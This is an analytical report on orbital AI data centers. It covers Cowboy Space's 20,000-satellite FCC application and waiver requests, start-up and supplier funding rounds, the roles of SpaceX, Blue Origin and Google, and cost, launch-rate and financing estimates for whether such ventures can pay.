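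The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) dates the application May 11, the day the company announced its Series B, while Warfield dates it May 14. Three rivals had already applied for more satellites, although Warfield calls Stampede the largest orbital data center plan on paper. SpaceX applied for up to one million, Starcloud for 88,000 and Blue Origin for 51,600, according to ISS Tracker's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers*.

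Cowboy Space's request for 20,000 satellites does not commit it to building them, particularly because it wants the FCC to waive the rules that would hold it to that number. Normally, the operator of a large constellation in low Earth orbit must launch half its satellites (10,000 for Stampede) within six years of getting a license and the rest within another three. The operator also posts a surety bond, a financial guarantee that it can lose if it misses the deadlines. These rules discourage companies from reserving frequencies they may never use.

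Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services* (2026) confirms that the company asked for relief from the deadlines and the bond. The company also wants to skip the processing round, in which the FCC jointly considers competing applications for the same frequencies. Its other requests include relief from part of the standard technical paperwork.

The company's main argument for the waivers is that Stampede would rely on lasers and barely use crowded radio bands. SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin asked for similar waivers on the same grounds. Laser beams are so narrow that they rarely interfere with other users, but 20,000 satellites, each larger than a soccer field, would take up just as much space in orbit whether they communicated by laser or radio. The waivers would also let the company start small. Forrester (2026), in *Cowboy Space wants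 20,000 satellites for Stampede*, quotes the application as saying that service could begin with "as little as a single satellite in orbit".

The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the safe and sustainable use of space, objected to the waivers in July. *SWF Filing* (2026) asks the FCC to deny or postpone all of them until the company provides enough technical detail to judge the risks at full scale. The foundation also wants the FCC to approve the Stampede constellation in phases, with the company proving its safety record before it can expand.

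The foundation mainly argues that a risk that looks small for one satellite adds up over thousands. If 99 percent of Stampede's satellites left orbit properly at the end of their lives, 200 would remain as debris. A collision risk of one in 1,000 per satellite would lead to about 20 collisions. If each returning satellite had a one-in-10,000 chance of hurting someone on the ground, the expected number of casualties would be two. About 16,000 active satellites were in low Earth orbit when the foundation wrote, so Stampede would more than double the total.

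Big Iron's design makes these concerns more serious. A satellite this large is a bigger target for debris, and one that failed at 1,000 km could stay in orbit for decades. Steel also survives reentry better than aluminum, so more of a falling stage could reach the ground. According to the foundation, the company promised in its application to follow the FCC's debris rules but did not include the numerical risk assessment they require. The company may well be able to produce one, since it has good reason to protect its own satellites from collisions.

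The FCC's Space Bureau, which handles satellite licenses, also sent Cowboy Space a letter on August 28 asking for missing details, including the satellites' dimensions, Nexithon Technologies reports. Cowboy Space published its 132 m by 73 m figure two months later, but it isn't clear whether the company has given the bureau everything it asked for.

Stampede was still awaiting FCC approval in late October, and the agency does not appear to have decided since. The rules could change before it does, because a 2026 FCC order on satellite licensing deals with processing rounds, deployment deadlines and surety bonds, the subjects of the company's main waiver requests. The application covers only the satellites, not the Big Iron rocket, so Cowboy Space will need separate permission from the FAA to launch it.

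## Venture money for orbital AI computing, 2025 to 2026

Cowboy Space and one rival, Starcloud, account for nearly all the known venture money raised by start-ups for orbital data centers in 2026. Starcloud has raised more in total and has a slightly higher valuation, although it plans to buy launches instead of building a rocket.

### Starcloud and Orbital

Starcloud, of Redmond, Washington, raised about $30 million in its first two years. In March 2026 it announced a $170 million Series A at a post-money valuation of $1.1 billion. The venture firm Benchmark led the first stage of the round and co-led the second with the private equity firm EQT, according to Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*. About a month later, Starcloud was seeking at least $200 million more at a valuation of about $2.2 billion, SpaceNews reported in *Starcloud seeks more orbital data center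 funding shortly after unicorn status*.

Starcloud said on August 21 that it had raised $250 million at a $2.3 billion valuation, Jayaprakash reported in *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026). Manhattan West, which had also invested in the Series A, led the round, and NVIDIA and Cisco invested for the first time. As with Cowboy Space, an existing investor led the round that set the new price.

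Starcloud's headline valuation doubled in five months, but its shares rose less. If the $2.3 billion includes the new money, investors valued the existing company at $2.05 billion, 86 percent more than in March. Starcloud had launched no satellites in between, so its work in orbit still consisted of one small satellite with an NVIDIA chip.

A third start-up, Orbital, is at a much earlier stage. The Los Angeles company raised $5 million in June 2026 from a group led by a16z speedrun, the start-up program of Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns shares in Cowboy Space. Orbital wants to spread computing over many small satellites, according to Tarre's *Orbital raises USD $5 million for AI compute satellites* (2026). It plans a test flight with SpaceX in 2027, according to Popa's *Orbital raises $5M to build AI data centres in orbit* (2026).

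| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Flown at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | March 2026 | $170 million | $1.1 billion | Benchmark, joined by EQT for the second stage | One small satellite with an NVIDIA chip |
| Cowboy Space | May 2026 | $275 million | $2 billion | Index Ventures | Nothing |
| Orbital | June 2026 | $5 million | Not disclosed | a16z speedrun | Nothing |
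| Starcloud | August 2026 | $250 million | $2.3 billion | Manhattan West | The same satellite |

Starcloud has a small lead in hardware. It has run an AI chip in orbit, which Cowboy Space does not expect to do until Reason-2 flies in 2027. Starcloud's next two satellites, also due in 2027, will have 8 kilowatts each, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Starcloud Added a $250 Million Series A Extension* (2026). Its long-term plan is for 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing, the same total as Stampede. That is about 230 kilowatts per satellite, almost 30 times as much as the 2027 satellites will have. Cowboy Space needs an increase of at least 50 times.

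The companies differ most in how they plan to reach orbit. Starcloud is designing its large satellite, Starcloud-3, for SpaceX's Starship. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, said it was raising money partly because space on Falcon 9 was getting scarce as SpaceX moved to Starship. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, says the hard part is booking launches after Falcon 9 retires in 2028. Cowboy Space is paying to develop its own rocket to avoid depending on outside launch providers, a cost Starcloud avoids. Investors valued the two companies within about 15 percent of each other, so they do not seem to have paid a premium for the rocket.

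### Suppliers that could also serve orbital data centers

Several companies have raised money to make rockets, satellites or components that orbital data centers could use. Most would still have a business if no orbital data centers were built. Private companies rarely disclose orders by customer type, so the last column of this table is a judgment based on what each company sells.

| Company | Recent round | Product | Dependence on orbital computing |
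|---|---|---|---|
| Stoke Space | $1 billion | Reusable rockets | Low |
| K2 Space | $500 million | Large, high-power satellites | Low now, possibly higher later |
| Muon Space | $250 million | Satellites | Low |
| Apex | $200 million | Ready-made satellite platforms | Low |
| Ramon.Space | $124 million | Radiation-hardened computers for satellites | Moderate, but mostly not data centers |
| Star Catcher | $65 million | Power beamed to satellites | Low now, possibly higher later |

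Stoke, which raised a billion dollars in September 2026, wants to bring its upper stage back to Earth and fly it again, whereas Cowboy Space plans to leave its stage in orbit. Stoke could carry data center satellites, but it would also make money from communications and military launches. Its funding therefore shows that investors will still back a new rocket, but not what they think of orbital computing.

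The satellite makers also sell to a wide range of customers. Apex, a partner on Reason-1, raised $200 million in June, according to the law firm Milbank's *Space Business Review June 2026* (2026). Muon's August round valued it at $1.5 billion, as Riley reported in *Muon Space raises $250M at $1.5B valuation to scale up satellite output* (2026). Google invested in the round, according to Milbank's *Space Business Review August 2026* (2026). Google has an orbital AI project, but it built the test satellite for it with a different company, Planet.

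Ramon.Space is the closest of the six to orbital computing. Its computers have flown on a few hundred satellites over a decade, and the satellite operator SES is a customer. Nexithon Technologies' *Ramon.Space's $124M Series B Is a Bet on Satellite Compute* (2026) argues that the November round supports the narrow idea of satellites that process their own data, but is poor evidence that orbital data centers will replace those on the ground. That seems right, because such satellites are useful even if data centers stay on the ground.

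Star Catcher would gain more if data center satellites needed extra power, although those satellites would carry very large solar panels of their own.

The six rounds total about $2.1 billion, three times what Starcloud, Cowboy Space and Orbital raised in 2026, so counting the suppliers as orbital AI companies would make the field look four times as large. PitchBook (2026), which tracks private investment, links the growth of space companies to government demand for launch, sensing, communications and moving satellites between orbits, but does not list computing.

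### SpaceX, Blue Origin and Google

Most of the money that could go into orbital data centers belongs to much larger companies. SpaceX said at the end of January 2026 that it intended to put data centers in space, SiliconANGLE reported. It acquired Musk's xAI that month, gaining its own AI business. Musk then made orbital data centers a central part of the case for SpaceX's stock market listing, although many people in the data center industry doubted the technology, according to The Information.

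SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in the second quarter at $135 a share and raised about $85.7 billion, including proceeds from extra shares sold to the underwriters, according to the space investment firm Seraphim Space (2026). That total was more than 300 times the size of Cowboy Space's Series B. SpaceX's market value briefly passed $2 trillion.

SpaceX's AI income still comes from operations on Earth. In the third quarter its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion and overtook Starlink's, Gerut reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). The main sources included leasing out computing capacity and the chatbot Grok. Unlike a start-up, SpaceX can therefore work on orbital data centers for years without revenue from them.

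Anthropic is one of the companies renting that capacity. In the agreement announced on May 6, 2026, it also expressed interest in working with SpaceX on what xAI called "multiple gigawatts of orbital AI compute capacity". Two gigawatts would take 2,000 Big Iron satellites. Anthropic gave no date or price for the orbital capacity, according to SpaceNews' *Anthropic to consider using SpaceX orbital data center satellites*.

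The terms for computing on the ground are much firmer. Chowdhry, in *Anthropic*, reports from SpaceX's listing documents that Anthropic will pay about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two data centers in Memphis. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. At that rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX as much in about a week as Cowboy Space raised in its Series B. The orbital part of the agreement shows that a large buyer of computing takes orbital computing seriously enough to discuss it, but Anthropic has not promised to buy any.

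Blue Origin, which Bezos had financed himself since 2000, has also turned to outside investors. On December 7 it announced a round of more than $10 billion at a $140 billion valuation, Deutscher reported in *Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin raises $10B+ in first outside funding round* (2026). Bezos and the investment firm Coatue led the round, and Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI joined. Reports in July had put the valuation at $130 billion. The two figures are probably the pre-money and post-money values of the same deal, because they differ by about the amount invested.

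Blue Origin will spend part of its money on Project Sunrise, its planned constellation of 51,600 data center satellites. It also wants to launch New Glenn more often and build an internet constellation, and it has not said how it will divide the money. New Glenn has not flown since the May explosion, and Blue Origin expects to resume flights in January 2027.

Amazon has reserved 70 launches on a larger version of New Glenn for its internet satellites, and plans about 50 more on the current version. These launches support Bhatt's argument that rocket owners and their partners will use up much of the new capacity, but they also show that a large enough customer can still book launches.

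Google has taken a more cautious approach with Project Suncatcher. Its first test satellite launched on October 1 on the same SpaceX flight as Reason-1 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips, and engineers want to see how vibration, radiation and temperature affect the chips, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). Google is testing AI chips in orbit before Cowboy Space and needs no outside investors to fund the work.

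### How a listed SpaceX helps and threatens the start-ups

SpaceX's listing gave investors a public price for a company whose plans include orbital data centers. At $2 trillion, SpaceX was worth about 1,000 times as much as Cowboy Space. If Cowboy Space one day reached 1 percent of that value, it would be worth $20 billion, ten times its Series B valuation. This comparison makes Cowboy Space's $2 billion valuation easier to defend, but it is weak because SpaceX already has rockets, Starlink and a large AI business on the ground.

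A successful listing also shows venture funds that they can turn a stake in a space company into cash. It enriches early employees and investors, some of whom will put money into other space companies. Sriram reports in *Space startup funding holds near record highs* that the SpaceX listing attracted investors from outside the usual space funds and supported larger rounds. Fortune (2026) says SpaceX is why Blue Origin decided to raise money too.

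The effect began before SpaceX's shares started trading. Cowboy Space's $2 billion valuation leaked in March, and Starcloud was in talks at a $2.2 billion valuation in April. Space Capital (2026), another investment firm, wrote that SpaceX's expected listing had already forced large investors to reconsider how much they had invested in space companies. Both start-ups may owe part of their valuations to excitement about SpaceX, although no one can say how much.

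SpaceX is also the start-ups' most dangerous competitor. They rely on it for launches, and it can offer customers such as Anthropic computing on the ground immediately and in orbit later, while Cowboy Space has neither to sell yet. Big Iron would remove the dependence on SpaceX's rockets, but SpaceX would still compete for customers.

The listing also lets investors who want exposure to orbital data centers buy SpaceX shares, which they can sell on any trading day. Lucas Bishop of Seraphim Space told Reuters, in *Space startups secure record $20.8 billion funding as infrastructure bets surge* (2026), that SpaceX may have drawn attention away from smaller listed space companies. Three of those companies lost more than 30 percent of their value while private funding set a record, according to EconoTimes' *Private SpaceTech Investment Hits $20.8 Billion as Listed Shares Fall* (2026).

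A private company's valuation doesn't change until it next sells shares, so Cowboy Space's $2 billion valuation dates from the spring, before SpaceX listed and before these falls. If listed space companies stay weak, Cowboy Space's next investors will have cheaper alternatives to compare it with.

### Orbital computing's share of the total

Space companies raised more private money in the first nine months of 2026 than in any earlier full year. Seraphim Space counted $8.0 billion in the first quarter, $7.4 billion in the second and $20.8 billion in the third, a total of $36.2 billion. The third-quarter figure includes a $10 billion Blue Origin round that the company did not announce until December. Without that round, the total is $26.2 billion.

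Starcloud, Cowboy Space and Orbital together raised $700 million in the same nine months. The other trackers use narrower definitions or cover shorter periods, so the table compares each tracker's total with what the three companies had raised by the end of the period it covers.

| Source and scope | Period in 2026 | Total | Orbital data center start-ups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seraphim Space, all space companies | January to September | $36.2 billion | $700 million | 1.9% |
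| Seraphim Space, without Blue Origin | January to September | $26.2 billion | $700 million | 2.7% |
| Crunchbase News, space start-ups | January to late August | $20.3 billion | $700 million | 3.4% |
| PitchBook, space companies | January to June | $11.3 billion | $450 million | 4.0% |
| Seraphim Space, all venture funding | April to June | $205 billion | $280 million | 0.14% |

The Crunchbase News figure comes from a summary by Pipeline Road (2026). Space Capital's total is much larger, $36 billion for the first quarter alone, because it counts companies that use satellite data or signals in their products. Only $6.7 billion of that went to space infrastructure.

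The share also depends on what counts as orbital computing. ADA Space, a Chinese company, raised $517 million in the second quarter for satellites that use AI. Seraphim Space cites ADA Space and Cowboy Space as examples of computing in orbit, but classifies ADA Space as an Earth observation company. Including it would bring the nine-month total to $1.2 billion, still under 5 percent of space investment excluding Blue Origin. The $700 million may omit some small rounds, but it would take many of them to change the share much.

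Funding for AI infrastructure on the ground is harder to total, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money for models and data centers together. Those two took 43 percent of all start-up funding in the first half of 2026, according to Seraphim Space. Venture funding reached $205 billion in the second quarter alone, so they raised at least $88 billion over the half. The orbital start-ups raised $450 million in the same six months, about half a percent of that minimum.

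Orbital computing is a small part of venture investment, though it is growing fast from almost nothing. Cowboy Space's Series B was the tenth-largest private space deal of its quarter. The large companies could also quickly change the scale of the field. If SpaceX and Blue Origin put 1 percent of the roughly $96 billion they raised in 2026 into orbital data centers, that would exceed what the three start-ups have raised all year.

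### What the Big Iron announcement signals

No investor announced new money when Cowboy Space unveiled Big Iron. The unveiling is direct evidence only of what the company wants to build, and so far it provides little evidence about the wider market. Any conclusion about investors has to rest on the funding rounds before and after it.

Investors may now be willing to fund a whole orbital computing system, including the rocket. The Series B is some evidence of this, because its stated purpose was to develop the rocket. Companies in launch and related manufacturing also raised $16.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $6.4 billion without Blue Origin. But most of those companies can sell to any satellite operator, whereas Cowboy Space is designing a rocket around its own data center. Starcloud's higher valuation also shows that investors do not require an orbital data center company to own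 a rocket.

This view would gain support if another orbital data center start-up raised a large round to build its own rocket. A new investor leading Cowboy Space's next round and tying payments to engine tests would be stronger evidence, because that investor would have to judge the rocket itself. If Starcloud cannot book enough Starship flights after Falcon 9 retires and its valuation falls behind Cowboy Space's, that would show that investors value owning a rocket. If Starcloud books the flights easily, investors will have less reason to pay for one.

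Cowboy Space may also have presented an ambitious design to attract its next funding round. It will need more money, and it published the rocket's dimensions before testing a complete engine. Starcloud returned to investors soon after its Series A, which shows that a start-up in this field can raise again without launching anything new. A public unveiling would help Cowboy Space do the same.

Fundraising was probably one purpose of the event, as it is for most start-up announcements, but not the only one. Companies also announce rockets to recruit engineers and find customers, and Cowboy Space used the event to offer flights on Big Iron. The company had raised $275 million only five months earlier, and there are no reports that it is seeking more. The combustion chamber test shows that some of the money is going into hardware.

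The timing of Cowboy Space's next funding round should help show what investors are paying for. If the company raises money at a much higher valuation before the full engine test planned for summer 2027, that valuation will mainly reflect the design and enthusiasm about the field. If it waits until the engine has run for as long as a flight requires, the higher valuation will reflect test results. Publishing a weight breakdown and a cooling design that outside engineers could check would suggest that the company wants more than publicity.

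A narrower conclusion is that a few investors like Cowboy Space and its founder, Baiju Bhatt. Starcloud and Cowboy Space raised more than 99 percent of the $700 million, so almost all of the funding reflects investors' decisions about two companies. Three of Cowboy Space's investors, including Index, had already backed Bhatt at Robinhood. NVIDIA, which invested in both Starcloud and Blue Origin, sells the chips that orbital data centers would use, so it can benefit from the two companies' orders even if its investments in them do badly.

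One good reason not to dismiss the rounds entirely is that two separate groups of investors valued companies with similar goals at about $2 billion each. None of the investors named in Starcloud's two 2026 rounds was named in Cowboy Space's, and most have no known tie to Bhatt. The groups were not fully independent, because both knew that SpaceX was promoting the same idea, but personal loyalty to Bhatt cannot explain Starcloud's valuation.

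Who leads the next round will therefore matter more than how much it raises. If the lead is a firm with rocket expertise, no existing stake in Cowboy Space and no history with Bhatt, that would be evidence of wider confidence, particularly if the firm invested after SpaceX's shares had fallen. If Index leads again and existing investors supply most of the money, the round will be no better a guide to the market than the last one.

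## Whether the investment can pay

The Series B investors can make ten times their money only if Cowboy Space becomes worth at least $20 billion. To reach that value with orbital data centers, the company needs cheap, frequent launches and satellites that last long enough to repay their cost. It also needs customers willing to run their computing in orbit, and power on the ground must stay scarce enough to give them a reason to do so. Cowboy Space can work on its rocket and satellites, but it cannot control what its competitors on the ground charge.

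### What a megawatt costs

*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a study for the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed public estimate. It priced a cluster of 16 NVIDIA GPUs drawing 30.5 kilowatts at $4.1 million in orbit and $1.4 million on the ground. That is about $134 million per megawatt in orbit and $45 million on the ground. Servers and networking cost about $32 million per megawatt in either place. Everything else costs $102 million in orbit, about half of it for launch, and $12.5 million on the ground.

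The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that a one-gigawatt orbital data center would cost $170 billion, more than three times the cost on the ground. Launch and satellites make up about 60 percent of that, or $102 million per megawatt. The orbital cost would have to fall by 70 percent to match the cost on the ground, according to the firm's June announcement on BNN Bloomberg (2026). BNP Paribas, a French bank, estimated in March that launch alone would cost more than $100 million per megawatt at current prices, SatNews (2026) reports.

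| Estimate, per megawatt | In orbit | On the ground | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues | $134 million | $45 million | Construction, launch and chips |
| Wood Mackenzie | $170 million | Under $57 million | The whole facility |
| BNP Paribas | Over $100 million | About $50 million | Launch only in orbit, the whole facility on the ground |
| Barclays | $51 million | $16 million | Five years, apparently without chips |

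The estimates differ most on launch costs. The consultancy BCG calculates $30 million per megawatt at $1,500 per kilogram, less than a third of the BNP Paribas figure. That implies a spacecraft weighing 20 tonnes per megawatt, compared with the 34 to 59 tonnes that Turyshev calculated. The actual weight is unknown because nobody has built such a spacecraft.

Construction costs also understate the gap. Nishball and colleagues assume that an orbital facility lasts five years and one on the ground lasts fifteen, and that investors demand a higher return for the risk of space. Under those assumptions, a GPU costs $8.64 an hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. Nobody can replace broken chips in orbit, so the facility needs spares, and it also loses time to radiation. Including these factors raises the figures to $10.91 and $2.49, a ratio of more than four to one.

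They expect the ratio to fall to about 1.3 by the early 2030s and to reach parity around 2040. This forecast assumes much cheaper launches, radiators and solar panels, and enough progress on radiation protection and reliability. A ten-year venture fund that invested in 2026 would have to sell its shares before 2040.

### Who said "three times"

Around SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026, reports circulated of an estimate by Barclays analyst Brendan Lynch that data center capacity cost about three times as much in orbit as on the ground. Lynch put five-year costs at $51 billion per gigawatt in orbit and $16 billion on the ground, according to 董's Chinese summary of the research note, *巴克莱：太空数据中心成本是地面三倍，十年内难撼传统玩家*. Lynch concluded that orbital data centers would not threaten existing operators for ten years.

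Lynch's figures probably come from a public calculator that compares the costs of orbital and ground data centers. Its creator, the engineer Andrew McCalip, heads research and development at Varda, the company whose chief executive advised Bhatt. TechTarget reports that on July 20 the calculator gave $51.1 billion for orbit and $15.9 billion for the ground. Both match Lynch's figures after rounding. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation cites an earlier version, which gave $42.4 billion for orbit, "almost 3x" the ground cost. Neither Lynch nor McCalip appears to have confirmed the connection.

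The $16 billion figure for the ground data center looks too low to include chips. Nishball and colleagues put construction without computing equipment at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, and five years of electricity would account for most of the remaining $3.5 billion. Adding their $32 billion for computing equipment to both estimates raises the ground total to $48 billion and the orbital total from $51 billion to $83 billion. The orbital data center would then cost 1.7 times as much as the ground one, rather than three times as much.

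Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* takes this argument further. Futurum expects NVIDIA's next systems to approach $100 million per megawatt, which would make the extra cost of orbit a smaller share of the total. But the extra cost in dollars would remain, as would the satellite's shorter life. Expensive chips also make a failed launch more costly.

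### Google's $200 threshold

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google's study for Project Suncatcher, asked how cheap launch must become before it costs about as much as electricity on the ground. They spread the launch bill over the life of the satellite:

*c* = *pm*/(*PL*)

Here *c* is the yearly launch cost per kilowatt, *p* the launch price per kilogram, *m* the satellite's mass, *P* its power in kilowatts and *L* its life in years. The calculation uses a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kg, produces an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, launch costs about $14,700 per kilowatt each year. At $200 per kilogram, it costs about $810, which is within the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that American data centers pay for electricity each year.

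The comparison omits most of the costs, including those of buildings, chips and making the satellite. Even the energy cost is incomplete, because it excludes the satellite's solar panels. The study describes the calculation as a test of whether launch costs could stop being prohibitive, not a full economic analysis.

Google thinks the launch price could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if it keeps dropping by 20 percent each time the total mass launched doubles, as SpaceX's prices have done. That would take roughly 1,800 Starship flights, or 180 a year for ten years. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on the ground at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than every source on the ground at about $50.

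These forecasts depend on Starship, which is a problem for Cowboy Space because competitors could use it to launch cheaply. At $200 per kilogram, a competitor could launch a separate 25-tonne satellite for $5 million. Musk has said that the Falcon 9's upper stage, which SpaceX uses once, costs about $10 million to make. Big Iron would use up a larger stage on every flight. Although the stage replaces some of the satellite's structure, the whole flight seems unlikely to cost as little as $5 million. Cowboy Space's rocket would pay off best if its own launches became cheap while competitors still struggled to buy launches.

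### What one satellite could earn

SemiAnalysis assumes a conservative rent of $3 per GPU-hour, or about $12 million a year per megawatt of computing. Customers have paid as much as $50 million a year per megawatt for large blocks available soon. Whether a Cowboy Space satellite makes money depends on where its rent falls between these figures.

A satellite that earns $12 million a year would bring in $60 million over five years if every chip kept working. With the 9 percent yearly failure rate that Forethought derived from Meta's experience, it would bring in about $48 million. The chips and other computing equipment cost about $32 million. That leaves $16 million for the rocket flight, the solar wings, the radiators and five years of operations, which is very little given that a Falcon 9 launch sells for about $70 million.

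Turyshev reaches a similar limit by starting from the cost of ground infrastructure, which is $10 million to $40 million per megawatt without chips. To match that, an orbital operator must cover both launch and satellite with the same amount. For a one-megawatt spacecraft weighing 40 tonnes, this allows $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Falcon 9's launch price alone is at least three times higher.

At $50 million a year, the same satellite would earn almost $200 million and could pay for an expensive rocket. But buyers pay that premium for large amounts of computing they can use soon. Cowboy Space will have no computing to sell before late 2028, and its first satellite would supply only one megawatt.

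Rents could stay high because building data centers on the ground is difficult. There are queues for grid connections, and Wood Mackenzie reports long waits for gas turbines through 2030. According to 董, Barclays found that nearly half of 16 gigawatts of planned American capacity had run into obstacles and only 5 gigawatts were under construction.

Nishball and colleagues think chips are now a tighter limit than power and will remain so for the next few years. Cowboy Space would have to buy from the same short supply, so moving chips into orbit would not give AI companies more of them. Free sunlight also saves little, because in the same study all operating costs on the ground, mainly electricity, come to 21 cents of the $2.37 GPU-hour, or about 9 percent.

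Even if construction costs on the ground doubled to $25 million per megawatt, they would still be a quarter of the orbital figure. Orbit would win in the next few years only if ground capacity became nearly impossible to get. Nishball and colleagues also modeled such a shortage, with ground construction peaking in 2028 and then staying low for decades while chip production grows. Orbital computing then comes close to parity by the early 2030s.

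### Which work customers would send

Orbital data centers suit inference better than training. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares 8,000 server racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of about 100 kilowatts each. A useful measure of a network for training is how much data it can carry when half the machines send to the other half.

A ground network of *N* racks can use at least *N*/2 links at once for this, or 4,000 links for 8,000 racks. The same number of satellites can use about *N*^(2/3) links, or 400, if they are linked to their neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, and about *N*^(1/2), or 89, in a flat grid. If all the links are equally fast, the ground network carries at least ten times as much data. Van Berkel concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest models there is unlikely to compete with training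 on the ground.

Brendan Burke of Futurum Group disagrees, arguing that laser links in space could eventually connect larger clusters than optical fiber can on Earth. That would require many steerable lasers between satellites flying close together, at a scale nobody has tried.

Cowboy Space can avoid much of this problem by selling inference, because five racks in one satellite can run a large model without exchanging data with other satellites. Nishball and colleagues estimate that relaying messages around the planet may add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way. Most people using a chatbot would not notice that delay. So customers have no obvious technical reason to refuse orbital inference, but little reason to pay extra for it.

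### What 20,000 satellites would require

At one megawatt each, Stampede's 20,000 satellites would provide 20 gigawatts. Launching them over ten years would take 2,000 flights a year, or about 5.5 a day. But if each satellite lasted five years, the constellation would never grow beyond 10,000 at that rate. Keeping all 20,000 in service would take 4,000 flights a year, or about 11 a day.

SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcon rockets a month in 2025, according to van Berkel, and there were a little over 300 orbital launches worldwide that year. Cowboy Space would need more than twelve times the world total. If it launched from each pad every three days, it would need about 33 pads, or about eight of the four-pad Trailheads that Bhatt has described.

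Replacing the satellites would also send about 100,000 tonnes of old ones into the atmosphere each year. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of reentering satellites a year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C. That study assumed mostly aluminum satellites. Big Iron's stages would be steel, so the effects would differ, but regulators would still want to know what they were.

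Investors can make money without the full constellation. This table is based on the ordinary rent of $12 million per megawatt and five-year lives, and does not account for chip failures.

| Satellites in service | Power | Replacement flights a year | Yearly rent | Cost of one set of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 MW | 20 | $1.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 GW | 200 | $12 billion | $32 billion |
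| 20,000 | 20 GW | 4,000 | $240 billion | $640 billion |

A constellation of 1,000 satellites, 5 percent of Stampede, would bring in enough revenue to support a $20 billion valuation if the business were profitable. Even that constellation would take about 200 flights a year, more than SpaceX flew in 2025. Big Iron would need about 1,000 flights to put up the first 1,000 satellites. For comparison, the consultancy Bain estimates that deploying a gigawatt with Falcon 9 would take roughly 1,000 launches a year.

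### Money for the rocket

Cowboy Space has raised about $365 million, but Data Center Frontier considers its Series B far less impressive next to the combined cost of developing both a rocket and a megawatt data center.

SpaceX spent about $300 million on the first version of Falcon 9, a figure NASA checked in 2011, and Musk later said making the rocket reusable had cost about another $1 billion. Bezos said in 2017 that Blue Origin would spend $2.5 billion on New Glenn. Rocket Lab expected its spending on Neutron, a medium-sized reusable rocket, to reach about $360 million by the end of 2025. Stoke has not published a figure for its rocket, Nova, but the company has raised roughly $2.3 billion.

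| Rocket | Money spent or raised | First flight planned | First flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | $300 million, then about $1 billion for reuse | 2007 | June 2010 |
| New Glenn | $2.5 billion (2017 estimate) | 2020 | January 2025 |
| Neutron | About $360 million by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Had not flown by January 2026 |
| Nova | About $2.3 billion raised by Stoke | 2025 | Had not flown by January 2026 |

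Big Iron's planned thrust is between Neutron's and New Glenn's. A reasonable guess is that reaching its first flight will cost $500 million to $2.5 billion. The range is wide because the four companies count different things. Cowboy Space also has to pay for satellites and a factory from the money it has raised. It will probably need at least several hundred million dollars more before Big Iron flies, and possibly more than $2 billion.

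Chips for the first ten satellites would cost about $320 million at SemiAnalysis's prices, nearly as much as Cowboy Space has raised. Keeping 20,000 satellites supplied would take $128 billion of computing equipment a year, about a sixth of the $800 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026, by Barclays's count.

All four rockets missed their planned dates. If Big Iron ran three years late, as Falcon 9 did, it would fly in late 2031, and Cowboy Space would have to pay its staff through the delay. First flights also often fail. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets before one reached orbit in 2008. Cowboy Space would be wise to leave expensive chips off the first Big Iron.

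### Later rounds, loans and prepayments

Suppose an investor owns 10 percent of Cowboy Space after the Series B, a stake worth $200 million, and buys no more shares. The company then raises $3.5 billion in three rounds, each at a higher price.

| Round | Company's value after it | Investor's share | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series B | $2 billion | 10% | $200 million |
| $500 million raised | $3.5 billion | 8.6% | $300 million |
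| $1 billion raised | $6 billion | 7.1% | $429 million |
| $2 billion raised | $10 billion | 5.7% | $571 million |

The company's value has grown fivefold, but the value of the investor's stake has not quite tripled. For the investor to make ten times the original $200 million, Cowboy Space now needs to be worth $35 billion.

If a bad engine test forced the company to raise its next $500 million at a pre-money valuation of $1 billion, the investor's share would fall to 6.7 percent, worth $100 million. Venture investors' contracts often give them extra shares when the share price falls, which reduces the stakes of founders and employees. Investors can also protect their share by investing again, but that puts more of their money at risk.

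Loans don't dilute shareholders, but lenders want repayment whether or not the rocket works. A government guarantee can help because the government agrees to repay the lender if the company defaults. In October 2026 the Pentagon backed a $150 million loan for Stoke's second Florida launch pad, according to SatNews. Cowboy Space does not appear to have such a guarantee. A launch pad is also easier to borrow against than a satellite, because a lender cannot repossess a satellite or its GPUs in orbit. AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed billions against their chips, but those chips are on the ground.

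Customers could pay in advance. In 2008 NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for cargo flights to the space station, 18 months before Falcon 9 first flew. A similar contract would show that someone outside Cowboy Space wants its service and, if it included payments during development, would bring in money without selling shares. Customers could also supply their own chips and rent only power and cooling, which would spare the company its largest expense per satellite.

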